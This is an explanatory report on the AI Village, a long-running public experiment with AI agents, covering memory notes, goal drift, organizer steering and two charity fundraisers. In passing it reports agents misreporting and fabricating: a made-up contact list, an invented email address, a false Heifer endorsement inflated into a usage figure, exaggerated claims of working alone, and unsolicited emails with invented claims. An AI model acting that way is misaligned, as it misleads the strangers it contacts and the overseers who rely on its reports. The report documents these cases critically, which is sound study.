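# What multi-week experiments with AI agents show about strategic persistence

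## The experiments and what they are meant to show

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals for days or weeks at a time while anyone can watch online. It began on 2 April 2025, when AI Digest, a project of the US non-profit Sage, gave four AI models a computer each and a shared group chat, and told them to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. They were given no plan. According to Adam Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* (2025), in the first week the models searched the web, wrote Google Docs, chose the health charity Helen Keller International and opened a fundraising page that brought in $300. Visitors to the site also typed messages into the chat. GPT-4o repeatedly paused itself for unknown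 reasons, once for twelve hours.

Other groups have put agents in charge of shops and a café. All of these experiments bear on whether an AI system can stick with a goal for weeks when nobody breaks the work into steps for it, and find another way when the first one fails.

### Agents, scaffolds and context windows

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it cannot press a button by itself. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a computer, email and chat, so that it can act and see the results. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026) describes a loop in which the software sends the model a prompt that describes its situation and lists the tools it may use. The model replies in a fixed format that names one tool, for example a click at certain coordinates on the screen. A server performs the click, takes a screenshot and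 sends the model a new prompt that includes the screenshot. The model then picks its next action, and the loop repeats until the session ends.

The *scaffold* is the software around the model, which supplies its prompt, tools and memory and carries out its actions. It matters because either the model or the scaffold can cause an agent to fail. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith recalled that the older models from companies other than Anthropic kept missing the buttons they tried to click, so the team gave them a function that returns a button's pixel coordinates. Otherwise the team tries to keep the scaffold simple, because a structure that suits a weak model might hold back its stronger replacement.

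The *context window* is the limited amount of text and images that a model can take in at once. A few hours of screenshots and chat would exceed it, so the agents regularly write down what they want to keep and start again with their notes. By week three, most of what an agent knows about week one comes from those notes. Remembering last week's aim is easy for a person, but an agent has to rely on a chain of summaries, any one of which can leave something out.

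### From four agents to several dozen

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He took the idea to Sage in August 2024. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* (2025), he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and letting each pursue its own goal while the public watched. AI Digest tried the format with four agents and one common goal.

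Those four ran for two hours each weekday. According to AI Digest's timeline, this rose to three hours on 18 July 2025 and four hours on 22 October. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), counts seven agents in the summer and ten in the autumn, with 19 models and 16 goals in all between April and December. By June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents, still running four hours a day, and cost about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure. Christine Kozobarich, who follows the project as an outside observer, reported 27 agents running eight hours a day by August 2026 in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The agents now run from nine to five Pacific time, according to the project's newsletter, *AI Village*.

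The latest figures date from late November 2026. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a profile of one of the agents, compares 38 models in its charts. Some may no longer have been active by then, so 38 is an upper estimate of the number still running. The profiled agent had been active for 501 hours over 64 days, or about eight hours a day.

Individual runs have also become longer. The first fundraiser took roughly 60 hours of running time. Most later goals lasted between one and four weeks, but in 2026 some agents received their own goals and kept them for months. Claude Fable 5's only assignment from 6 July to 6 November 2026 was to make a profit from a merchandise store, according to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that another agent, whose assignment is to gain followers on a social site, has been active for 1,166 hours since it joined in March, nearly twenty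 times as long as the first fundraiser.

### What strategic persistence would look like

*Strategic persistence* means keeping a goal over many sessions while changing the means when they fail. An agent that spends a week pressing a button that doesn't work has kept its goal, but it isn't being strategic because it never tries another means. If it gives up on the button and builds a spreadsheet instead, it has changed its means, and quite possibly its goal as well. Researchers can't observe persistence directly, but they can check a run's logs to see whether the agents keep the goal, act jointly, and recover from setbacks.

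The first part of strategic persistence is keeping the goal. It counts in an agent's favour if most of its actions still serve the goal after it has cleared its context many times, without a reminder from the organizers. It counts against the agent if its work shifts to something else without an instruction to change, which is known as goal drift. OpenAI's o3, for instance, regularly left its assignments to work on spreadsheets, as Tekofsky reports. An agent's ability to state its goal proves very little, because the scaffold repeats the current goal in the prompt. Evaluators have to look at how the agent spent its time, and even that takes judgement. Claude Fable 5.1, whose goal was to write an AI safety paper and maximize its citations, wrote the paper and then spent five weeks on a daily routine of counting downloads, which resembles the goal but does almost nothing to advance it.

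Joint action matters because most Village goals belong to the group, and one agent can hold on to a goal that the group has lost. Good evidence of it would be that one agent builds on what another has made, or catches another's mistake before it spreads. The best evidence would be a group that gets further than one agent could alone, but this requires a comparison run. AI Digest has done a few of these, and Tekofsky found that a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village. Duplicated work and shared errors are evidence against joint action. For example, when o3 made up a contact list of 93 people, the other agents believed in it too, and the group lost more than eight hours. Polite and enthusiastic chat between agents should not count as evidence either way.

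An agent recovers from a setback if it notices that a method has failed and switches to one that works. During the first fundraiser, the agents repeatedly failed to share files with each other until Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that had joined partway through, shared an image through the file-sharing service LimeWire. If an agent repeats the failed step, gives up, or blames the computer for its own misclicks, that is evidence against recovery. So is a rescue from outside, although a summary of the run can easily make it look like a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once drafted a thank-you email to donors and invented the address. Tekofsky recounts that the agent got past the problem only after a human pointed out that no amount of debugging would help.

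A negotiation or game that lasts minutes cannot show much about strategic persistence. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, cites a study in which Google researchers had language models play the donor game, a standard test of cooperation from behavioural economics. Claude cooperated with copies of itself, while the Gemini and OpenAI models of the time did not. Researchers can repeat such a game hundreds of times under fixed conditions, which nobody can do with a month of fundraising. But a short game usually fits inside one context window, so it does not test whether the model loses track of its task. The rules list the permitted moves, so the model need not invent new ones. The effects of a bad round end with the game, which is too short for a false note from Monday to mislead the agent on Thursday, or for the agent to abandon its assignment out of something like boredom. People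 began running experiments for weeks because these failures take time to appear. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) calls the experiments odd, but he counts the Village, along with a shop and a café under AI managers, among the best available attempts to measure how far models fall short on messy real-world work.

### The dispute over whether to run it

AI Digest says it wants to help people understand what current AI systems can do. According to Tekofsky, benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings and do not show how an agent with a computer, internet access and a vague assignment handles ambiguity, what it does when it gets stuck, or whether it makes things up. Tekofsky calls the events of the Village existence proofs. An existence proof is a documented case that shows something can happen, but not how often or why.

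On 24 June 2025 Kokotajlo published *My pitch for the AI Village* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He announced a donation of $100,000 and guessed that funders of AI safety should spend about $4 million a year on the project, though he noted that he was biased because the idea was partly his. Pictures that successive versions of an image generator make from the same prompt convey progress better than any score, he argued, and the Village could do the same for agents. He also called it "kinda an anti-benchmark", because the agents must work out for themselves which manageable piece of the goal to attempt, and because they may recruit people to help, which most tests do not allow.

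The obvious objection to the Village is that it mainly feeds hype and so helps AI companies raise money. Kokotajlo raised this himself and answered that the companies already have plenty of hype, and that the benefits of public awareness outweigh any the project adds. One commenter argued that people can already see chatbots improving from year to year and that companies work hard at flashy demonstrations, so anyone who wants a slowdown should pay for advocacy directly. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents. This is a fair defence of the Village as research, but it does not show whether watching the Village changes anyone's mind about AI for the better, and neither side had more than anecdotes on that point.

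Kokotajlo took more seriously the worry that a test of ability gives companies a target to train against if they can run it repeatedly. A second commenter thought that such tests do net harm by default. Kokotajlo agreed that this was his main concern, admitted to "taking a leap of faith in humanity", and asked whether he should instead suppress information about what AI can do. The commenter answered that sharing a finding is different from building a mechanism that gives companies easy feedback, though it was unclear how much the Village did the latter. In its early form it probably did little of this, because a month of fundraising among curious strangers would be hard to train against.

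Later comments raised the opposite concern from hype. One reader feared that people who see an agent lost in its own documents will conclude that agents are useless and therefore harmless. Another withdrew support after months of watching because the agents' failures had become endearing. Kokotajlo answered that if the project makes people expect slower progress, that may be the correct lesson. But he was "quite worried" that the Village understates the models' abilities, because the scaffold may be poor, the models had no training in using it, and the agents get in each other's way. This concern matters much more than hype for the study of persistence, because if he is right, a failure in the Village is only weak evidence that the model could not have done better elsewhere.

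The project has also imposed on people who never agreed to take part. Over the 2025 holidays, AI Digest asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and some sent unsolicited thank-you emails. One went to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. Simon Willison, a software developer who traced the email to the Village, said he totally understood the rage. AI Digest told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages and now requires them to get approval before contacting a stranger.

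A commenter from Lighthaven, a venue that had declined to host an event for the agents, pointed out that people from AI safety circles sometimes acted as the agents' facilitators. The commenter thought this undermined the point of the experiment, which was to see whether agents could win over outsiders. A member of the AI Digest team mostly agreed and said the team was trying runs with the public chat switched off. The team member added that it still makes sense to ask sympathetic people for help, and that an agent that worked this out by itself would be showing some strategic ability. It seemed to the team member that the agents of mid-2025 could not yet do this.

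## How a run of several weeks works

### One turn of the loop

The model behind an AI Village agent keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each new prompt has to contain everything the agent will know. According to Binksmith, the prompt opens with the organizers' text on the situation, the tools and the current goal. The agent's memory follows, a long text that the agent has written for itself. The prompt ends with recent group chat messages, the agent's latest actions on its computer, and its thoughts as it took them. According to AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, some agents also have their own goal, which the scaffold adds below the shared one.

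An agent filling in the form for a fundraising page might see a button marked "Continue" in its latest screenshot. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and clicks the button. The next screenshot shows either the second page of the form or the first page again. If it shows the first page, the model has to work out from the picture and its recent actions whether the site failed or the click missed. Then it picks its next action.

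Some models need help to work within this loop. The organizers told the Gemini agents never to put two tool calls in one response, such as a click followed by typing, presumably because the second would run before the model saw the result of the first. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works through typed commands and sometimes asks another agent to operate a graphical program for it.

The longest-running agent took an action about every 20 seconds while active. By late November 2026, it had taken 358,414 actions in 2,038 active hours, according to AI Digest's profile of the agent, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

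Outsiders cannot check the exact wording of the prompts, because AI Digest has not released the scaffold's code or the raw calls to the models. It does publish a dated list of changes to the prompts, tools and memory system, and asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about how the agents' behaviour changed over time. This matters in a run of many months, because an agent may keep the same name for a year while its scaffold changes.

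### Notes between sessions

Every action lengthens the record of recent events, so after about 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to call a tool named "consolidate". In this step, called *memory consolidation*, the agent writes down what to keep, the scaffold adds the entry to the end of the agent's memory, and a new session starts from the updated memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer sessions average 35 actions and start about twelve minutes apart, so whatever was on its screen half an hour ago has probably been lost unless it made a note.

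The timing of the note can matter as much as its content. In September 2026, an agent called GLM-5.2 consolidated too early during a group exercise and missed everything that followed. AI Digest reports that it then filed reconstructed notes and admitted this without being asked.

If the agent only added entries, its memory would eventually fill the context window. When the memory passes a maximum length, the agent has to write a shorter version, which completely replaces the old one. The organizers ask the agent to keep as much information as it can, and the scaffold rejects a version that is too short, so that an agent cannot erase most of its past in one careless rewrite. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) recounts how Gemini 3.1 Pro found this minimum by experiment. It tried to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, and the scaffold rejected the rewrite because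 it must have at least 7,500 characters, or somewhat more than a thousand words. Ordinary entries have no minimum length. The organizers told the agents that forced rewrites were uncommon.

The memory carries over when the organizers set a new goal. An agent that has spent a month on a shop therefore begins the next project with its notes about the shop, including any mistakes in them.

An agent can also look up earlier events by asking a question about a range of dates. Another model then reads the full chat transcript for that period and writes an answer. This helps only if the agent suspects that something is missing. The search also seems to cover only the chat, so it would miss anything an agent did on its own computer and never mentioned to the others. Kozobarich found that the agents had not made a habit of using the search tool. They wrote documents about lessons learned, did not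 go back to them, and later learned the same lessons again.

On 25 May 2026 the organizers made memory the agents' goal for the day. They told the agents that the scaffold would not change but that agents could set up storage outside it. Agents in both chat rooms arrived at much the same design, a short internal memory that points to files in an online repository. During the previous goal, Claude Opus 4.7 had written itself a rule to check whether it had already sent a message, but had then sent the same feedback twice anyway. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 responded with a script that blocks duplicate messages by making the agent fill in a short form before it posts.

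Later events support that diagnosis, although most of the evidence is the agents' own remarks. Claude Opus 5 spent the summer and autumn of 2026 disproving mathematical conjectures. In September it admitted that it had written a lesson in its notes "and then ignored" it. In October it reported that an automatic check for duplicates had just saved it for the 46th time, because it had already disproved the top two conjectures on its list. The check kept that lapse from doing much harm, but it did not catch everything. A few days later, the agent announced a new disproof and withdrew it within the hour, when it realized that it had found the same one months before.

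### How a fact changes in the notes

When an agent rewrites its memory, it can lose a fact, or keep the fact but lose the reason for doubting it. Suppose an agent notes on Monday that an email probably went out, although it saw no confirmation. On Tuesday it shortens this to "email sent". By Friday its memory contains "contacted the charity, awaiting reply", so it waits. Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before. Within a session, the agent could have checked its log and found that the confirmation was missing, but Kozobarich observes that after several summaries only the conclusion is left.

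Successive versions of a real memory show smaller changes of the same kind. In May 2026 the other agents trained a temporary colleague to act as their leader. On 29 May this agent opened the Village's public website, which shows each agent's screen live, and mistook its own screen for that of a colleague whose display had frozen. It tried to help by clicking, and wrote in the chat that the leader seemed to be stuck. In one version of its memory, which AI Digest has published, it noted that it must never open that page in Firefox, and that it could observe other agents through the chat or a programming interface. The next version extended the ban to every browser, no longer mentioned the programming interface, and added two quotations from the agent's chat messages.

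The wider ban is sensible, since the page would look the same in any browser. But an agent that reads only the later version cannot tell which part came from experience and which part the writer added. The quotations may be accurate, or the model may have composed them to fit the story. Rewriting does not always remove doubt, since both versions give the time of the incident as approximate. Before each of these rewrites, the agent also remarked that its memory broke off mid-sentence and that it needed to complete the thought. Anything it added there would have looked like the rest of its memory.

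Another agent recorded a temporary instruction as permanent in its notes. On 3 November 2026 an organizer told Gemini 3.1 Pro that its Twitter messages had become repetitive, and offered it a week off from posting and from contacting people. Two days later its memory, which AI Digest shows in part, included her request to refrain "during this time", but the status line below listed the Twitter campaign as terminated and its methods as "permanently suspended". A careful reader could still tell from the quotation that the break was temporary, but a shorter rewrite of the memory could easily have dropped the quotation and kept the status line. The same memory listed the Village's current goal as running for two to five weeks, although the goal was already four months old.

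In the most harmful example in Kozobarich's account, agents working on global poverty built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International. Heifer politely declined, probably with an automated reply. The agents treated the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and wrote this into memory as a point to include in all future messages. Every new session then began with the false endorsement in its notes, and by the end the agents were telling strangers that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Memory was only part of the cause, since an agent still had to invent the number.

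A belief can survive in this way for weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had problems with its computer and came to believe that an adversary was sabotaging it. On 22 June 2026 the organizers asked all the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the agents persuaded Gemini to try a simple download and a simulated installation, both of which worked, and it withdrew the theory. Notes can preserve a correction as well as an error. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* found the correction in Gemini's memory at the end of that day and again a week later. It is hard to say how much of the original belief came from the notes, because a model that often misclicks could have reached the same conclusion anew each day.

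An omission is harder to repair than a false line, because the agent has nothing to test. Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and "never tweets again". The account still exists and the password may still work, but the agent has no reason to search for the account if the rewrite leaves it out and nothing else in the prompt mentions it. With luck, another agent or an old project file may remind it.

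### What keeps the goal in place

The agent does not need its notes to keep track of its goal, because the goal is repeated in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every call. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's average pace of 176 actions an hour, an agent receives its goal about 1,400 times in an eight-hour day.

Each goal starts with a kickoff message in the chat, usually on a Monday. The message of 25 May, for example, told the agents that their previous goal was over and that they could write this in their memories, assigned them to chat rooms, stated the new goal, and said how long to work on it. An agent that moves cleanly from one project to the next has therefore had help with the transition.

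During the week the organizers watch the agents and occasionally send a steering message to redirect or unblock them. Binksmith says they usually sent one to four a week when the agents ran for 20 hours a week, so the agents could work for five to 20 hours between messages. Some messages explain a feature of the scaffold that the organizers had forgotten to describe. Others correct agents that have strayed far from the goal, although the organizers often let them stray to see where they end up.

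A single message from an organizer can change the outcome of a week. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) describes a group of agents who were assigned to complete computer games in June 2026 and raised their score by running millions of rounds of an arithmetic program. They stopped when the organizer messaged them, and went on to finish sixteen classic text adventures. Anyone who read only the final result would wrongly credit the agents with correcting themselves.

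The usual count also leaves out some forms of help. One is an automatic nudge for idle agents, which the organizers added after Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly quit early, once with 80 minutes left. In August 2026 agents that were waiting on purpose began to receive the nudges, and the organizers switched them off. The count also excludes visitors' chat messages, which the organizers allowed until August 2025, and the approvals that agents now need for outreach.

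Most goals also end within one to four weeks, so agents have little time to lose sight of them, and the next goal replaces whatever the agents have drifted into doing. The individual goals of 2026 lasted four months, but the organizers intervened in those too. On 12 August an organizer asked every agent to check whether its work served its goal, and many corrected themselves. In October, after Twitter had suspended its account, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a new target of gaining followers on a different site.

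The reminder contains the goal, but it does not list which methods have already failed, who has promised to reply, or what the agent planned to try next. The agent needs this information to change methods when one fails, and each new session gets it mainly from the notes.

### Calendar time and running time

The first fundraiser lasted 38 days, from 2 April to 9 May 2025. Two hours on each of the 28 weekdays would make 56 hours, but AI Digest's timeline gives 66, so the agents must have run somewhat more than the weekday schedule implies. Those 66 hours are about 7 per cent of the campaign, or just over a week and a half of work for a person with a 40-hour week. The next large project, an event for 100 people, took 34 days and only 48 running hours.

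Later runs have many more running hours per week. One week in June 2026 had 20, and AI Village's current eight-hour day makes a 40-hour week. On that schedule, agents reach the first fundraiser's total running time in less than nine working days. The four-month goals covered 90 weekdays, or about 720 hours if the eight-hour day applied throughout, eleven times as long as the fundraiser. Comparing "a month" in 2025 with "a month" in late 2026 is therefore misleading unless both are measured in hours.

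At Gemini 2.5 Pro's later rate of five sessions an hour, 66 hours would come to about 330 sessions. The early agents may have worked at a different rate, but the structure was similar. The apparent five weeks of persistence consist of daily shifts of about two hours, divided into short sessions that are connected by notes, with the goal restated each time. The model can continue a plan it doesn't remember making, as long as it reads its notes and leaves enough information for the next session.

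Calendar time still matters because events continue while the agents are off. Donors reply overnight, and a website can suspend an account over the weekend. An agent's next prompt directly follows the last one whether twenty seconds or three days have passed, so it has to work out the elapsed time from dates and timestamps. Gemini 3.1 Pro once set itself a pause, miscalculated its length, and missed an entire launch day.

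## Two charity fundraisers and the part people played

AI Digest has twice given its agents the same fundraising goal. They raised $1,984 in the spring of 2025, and a team of much stronger models raised $510 in April 2026. Language models did not get worse at this kind of work in that year, but the agents' contact with people changed. In 2025, people gave the agents ideas, corrections and distractions, and donated money, mostly as spectators.

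### The first campaign

In both years the goal was to "collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can". The four agents in 2025 began by comparing charities. According to Binksmith, OpenAI's o1 built a spreadsheet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up how cost-effective Helen Keller International was. GPT-4o at first preferred the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, a profile of the agent written by a Claude model. The group settled on Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children in sub-Saharan Africa. Within two weeks the agents added the Malaria Consortium, which gives young children preventive drugs during the malaria season.

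Each charity had its own page on the donation site JustGiving with a target of $3,500, which the agents gave as the approximate cost of saving one life. On 9 May, the last day, they posted a final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible per dollar. They reported raising $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from nine for the Malaria Consortium, together 28 per cent of the combined target of $7,000. The JustGiving page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* also shows $1,481, so the agents' post is not the only source for the larger figure.

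Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that could bring in donations. It opened the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, held a question-and-answer session, sent out a press release and wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum. Tekofsky credits it with raising most of the money, and it was the only one of the original four agents to stay for the whole campaign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to open a donation page at the same time but got stuck at the checkbox confirming it was not a robot, although visitors urged it to click. The agents had divided the social media sites among themselves, and o1 took Reddit. It wrote comments to earn enough standing to post in the relevant forums, but Reddit suspended it as a bot first. GPT-4o spent days trying to set up a cryptocurrency wallet for donations but could not get past the PIN creation screen.

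The organizers replaced the weaker models as new ones came out. GPT-4.1 took GPT-4o's place on 15 April and was so unhelpful that the organizers eventually asked it to go to sleep. According to Tekofsky, it misreported what other agents were doing, abandoned tasks it had taken on, and wrote documents that nobody used. On 16 April, o3 replaced o1 and mostly made images for the campaign. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet left.

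Most of the money had come in by then. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final notes, which AI Digest has published, list $1,451 from 16 supporters for Helen Keller International on 23 April and about $253 for the Malaria Consortium. That makes $1,704, or 86 per cent of the final total, although the same notes give the sum as $1,678. In the remaining 16 days the Helen Keller page gained one supporter and $30. Donations slowed just as stronger models were taking over. This is easier to explain if most donors were spectators, and those who wanted to give had done so early, than if the total mainly reflected the agents' skill.

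Donors would never see much of the agents' work. In a little over three weeks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet created about 73 Google Docs, including action plans, donor tracking systems and social media schedules, according to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. GPT-4o spent hours of its first day sharing a single document with its three colleagues. From about the thirteenth day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept announcing that it had drafted a press release and would now format it. It noticed the repetition and said so in the chat, but continued anyway. On its last full day, it began three "final" checks of the donation pages within eight minutes. Tekofsky writes that the organizers eventually had to urge the agents to do something other than write documents and progress trackers. Even then, the agents often did not know what to do next.

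AI Digest gives the campaign's length as 38 days, counting calendar days. Tekofsky gives 30, which appears to count only the days on which the agents ran. Those would be the 28 weekdays and probably two weekend days near the start, since GPT-4o's profile lists 12 days in the Village between 2 and 15 April, a period with ten weekdays. But Tekofsky's recap also uses the calendar count, reporting that on "Day 35" the agents discovered that each had its own computer, after weeks of believing that they shared one.

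### Visitors in the chat

Some visitors helped the agents through the chat during the first campaign. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used ChatGPT to make a profile picture for its Twitter account at a viewer's suggestion. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept entering email addresses in the wrong box while trying to share a document, a visitor named Zak told it to enter only the addresses, which worked.

Other visitors treated the agents as free assistants or toys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made versions of the arcade game Arkanoid, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave someone maths lessons in Spanish. One visitor wanted a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, and another got the agents to try to set up a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. Claude 3.5 Sonnet briefly investigated a possible connection between effective altruism and the video game company EA Sports. The organizers had to introduce moderation earlier than planned.

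The agents differed in how easily visitors could divert them. GPT-4o agreed to almost anything, and once tried to download a Pokémon emulator for someone who was probably joking. According to its profile, Claude 3.5 Sonnet politely declined games and controversial tweets, but Tekofsky's list of distractions includes it watching cat videos. Tekofsky concludes that the agents mostly pursued their goal, or at least their best understanding of it. Given how often they were interrupted, this is some evidence of persistence, but it is hard to tell how much was the agents' own doing, because visitors who asked about the fundraiser in the open chat also reminded them of it.

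Donors came from the same public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded four gifts to the Malaria Consortium, and two came with messages to the agents, "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!" Neither message mentioned malaria. Tekofsky (2026) compares the two campaigns in *More capable AI, less money raised* and calls the people watching the agents the main source of the 2025 donations. So the website that streamed the agents, which they had not built, was probably their best advertisement.

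### A closed chat and a rule about strangers

The organizers closed the chat to the public in the summer of 2025. Binksmith dates this to August, while Tekofsky places it midway through a contest between merchandise stores that ran from 26 June to the middle of July. Both dates may be right, because the organizers experimented with switching the chat off before they did so for good.

Binksmith explains that the first agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". Newer models could get started on their own, and the organizers wanted to be confident that any strategy they saw was the agents' own. The agents are still not fully separated from people, since they browse the web and have email addresses, and people sometimes write to them with advice. Binksmith says this is rare and that the agents often do not read their email.

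Without the chat, visitors could no longer steer the agents so easily, but they could still buy from them. The agents sold about $200 of merchandise in the store contest, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and gained 98 subscribers for a newsletter. Tekofsky calls these achievements almost fully autonomous, and adds that Village viewers were often the audience and customers. That is a fair description of who did the work, but when viewers were the customers, the agents did not have to find a market, which is usually the hard part.

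A second restriction followed the unsolicited emails of late 2025, some of which contained invented claims. The holiday thank-you notes were honest enough. In one that Willison found, GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a group that teaches computing skills to researchers, for their lessons and workshops, and said no reply was needed. The message is polite, but someone still has to open it, and it contains nothing useful to them.

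Agents now have to name the recipient and submit the text through an approval tool before they contact a person or post on a site meant for people. The organizers approve a message only if it would provide substantial value to the recipient. According to Binksmith, the agents had often overestimated that value or had not considered it. Agents don't need approval to reply to someone who wrote first or to contact AI agents outside the Village.

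A request for a donation usually does little for the person who receives it, so appeals to strangers were among the messages least likely to meet the rule's standard. Appeals to other AI agents needed no approval.

### The second campaign

AI Digest repeated the goal in April 2026 for the Village's first anniversary. The agents unanimously chose Doctors Without Borders and opened a page called *AI Village Turns 1* on the donation site Every.org, with a target of $5,000. The team was Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, joined towards the end. The older models spent most of the campaign in a separate chat room, playing a role-playing game.

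The money arrived slowly. On 7 April Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that three supporters had given $115. By then the agents had a figure to beat. One agent's web page mentioned $232, which the group took for the total of the 2025 fundraiser. They passed it on 10 April. The agent gemini-3-1-pro announced $235 from six donors in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community.

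The real total was more than eight times as high. An organizer told the agents this on 14 April, and they immediately changed their target to $2,000. The agent that had declared victory, gemini-3-1-pro, rewrote another of its posts as a correction, titled *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, which gave both the wrong figure and the right one. A Claude model's summary of the campaign on AI Digest says the agents had believed the $232 figure for weeks. That is probably an exaggeration, since the campaign was then less than two weeks old.

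The agents deserve credit for correcting the record in public and carrying on, but they could probably have avoided the mistake with one web search, because AI Digest had published the 2025 result under the title *Agents raise $2,000*. Nobody on the team seems to have checked a number that made their own work look good. It is unclear how much the error hurt the fundraiser, since the agents did not stop at $235 and asked for a seventh donor in the same post that announced the victory.

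After the correction they produced far more than the agents of 2025 had. They made a 29-page campaign website, two YouTube videos, a trivia game and a game about medical supplies. They also wrote guides to getting employers to match donations, and a poem that readers could unlock once donations reached $500. The agents divided the work more sensibly too. According to gemini-3-1-pro, in *We are 5 AI Agents who built a 29-page Charity Website*, GPT-5.4 managed the data and Twitter, the two Opus models built the interactive pages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled websites that needed a mouse, because the other agents' screens kept freezing. When a faulty edit changed "$360 raised" to "$60 raised" on the live site, two agents noticed and repaired all 29 pages.

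The team also had some human help, although that post describes it as having worked entirely on its own. A viewer called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same person pointed out that links under the videos were cut off, suggested making a game, and objected to a page that generated thank-you letters, because the letters did not really come from the agents. The agents made the fixes within minutes. Tekofsky, an organizer, pushed them to do more than post links and to "apply all your creativity". Closing the chat had therefore reduced the agents' helpers from a crowd to one very attentive viewer and the staff.

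### Advertising to other machines

Tekofsky found that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. By 2026 there were blogs and message boards for AI agents, and the team kept talking to agents outside the Village, as it had the previous week. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus 4.6 or its successor wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, where people might have seen the promotion, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 177 after three weeks of the first campaign.

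Habit was only part of the reason. Another post, gemini-3-1-pro's *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, describes several unanswered requests to post on sites such as Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum. Meanwhile the team used the sites where it could already post, among them ClawPrint and two other platforms for agents. The approval tool had arrived only on 14 April, and a technical fault lost every request from its first day. Agents could therefore stay active by writing to other agents while they waited for permission to write to people.

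At least one agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, realized that the Village agents on these sites were mostly talking among themselves, and it marked the threads in its memory as ones to avoid. When it later shortened its notes, it turned this sensible observation into a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". According to AI Digest's summary, the team turned towards human readers only after it was criticized.

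The time on agent platforms was of some use. One donor on the Every.org page signed jointly with their own Claude model and thanked the Village for an earlier project in which the two sets of agents had talked. Another gift came from a person who had helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for agents. These people found the fundraiser through their interest in AI agents, much as the viewers had in 2025. An appeal that ended "Are you an agent? Tell your human to donate!" therefore had a plausible audience, though a small one.

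### Why the total fell

The second campaign raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the first year's total. Every.org shows $505 of this, and the other $5 may have come through the charity's own donation page, which the agents also advertised. The two runs differed in nearly everything except the wording of the goal.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 calendar days | About three weeks |
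| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1, GPT-4o; later GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro; later Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 |
| Agents at one time | Four | Four, later six |
| Public chat | Open | Closed |
| Contact with strangers | No approval needed | Approval needed |
| Novelty | First fundraiser of its kind | Many people already use agents at work |
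| Charity | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Donation site | JustGiving | Mainly Every.org |
| Combined target | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Main promotion | Twitter | Sites for AI agents |
| Supporters | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |
| Total | $1,984 | $510 |

Tekofsky argues that the agents performed more impressively than the year before, but people were less excited to follow along, and the people who follow along are the ones who donate. The chat was closed, so visitors could no longer talk to the agents or help them. An AI fundraiser was also less novel, since people had begun to use agents seriously at work. If this explanation is right, the comparison cannot be repeated cleanly, because no later fundraiser run by AI agents can be as novel as the first.

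The donor figures fit that explanation fairly well. If nobody gave to both charities in 2025, the number of donors fell by a third and the average gift by three fifths, so smaller gifts account for more of the loss than the drop in donors does. Someone who has spent several evenings chatting with the agents may well give $80 where a casual reader gives $20. But there were so few donors that two or three generous people could have produced much of the difference, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with the agents.

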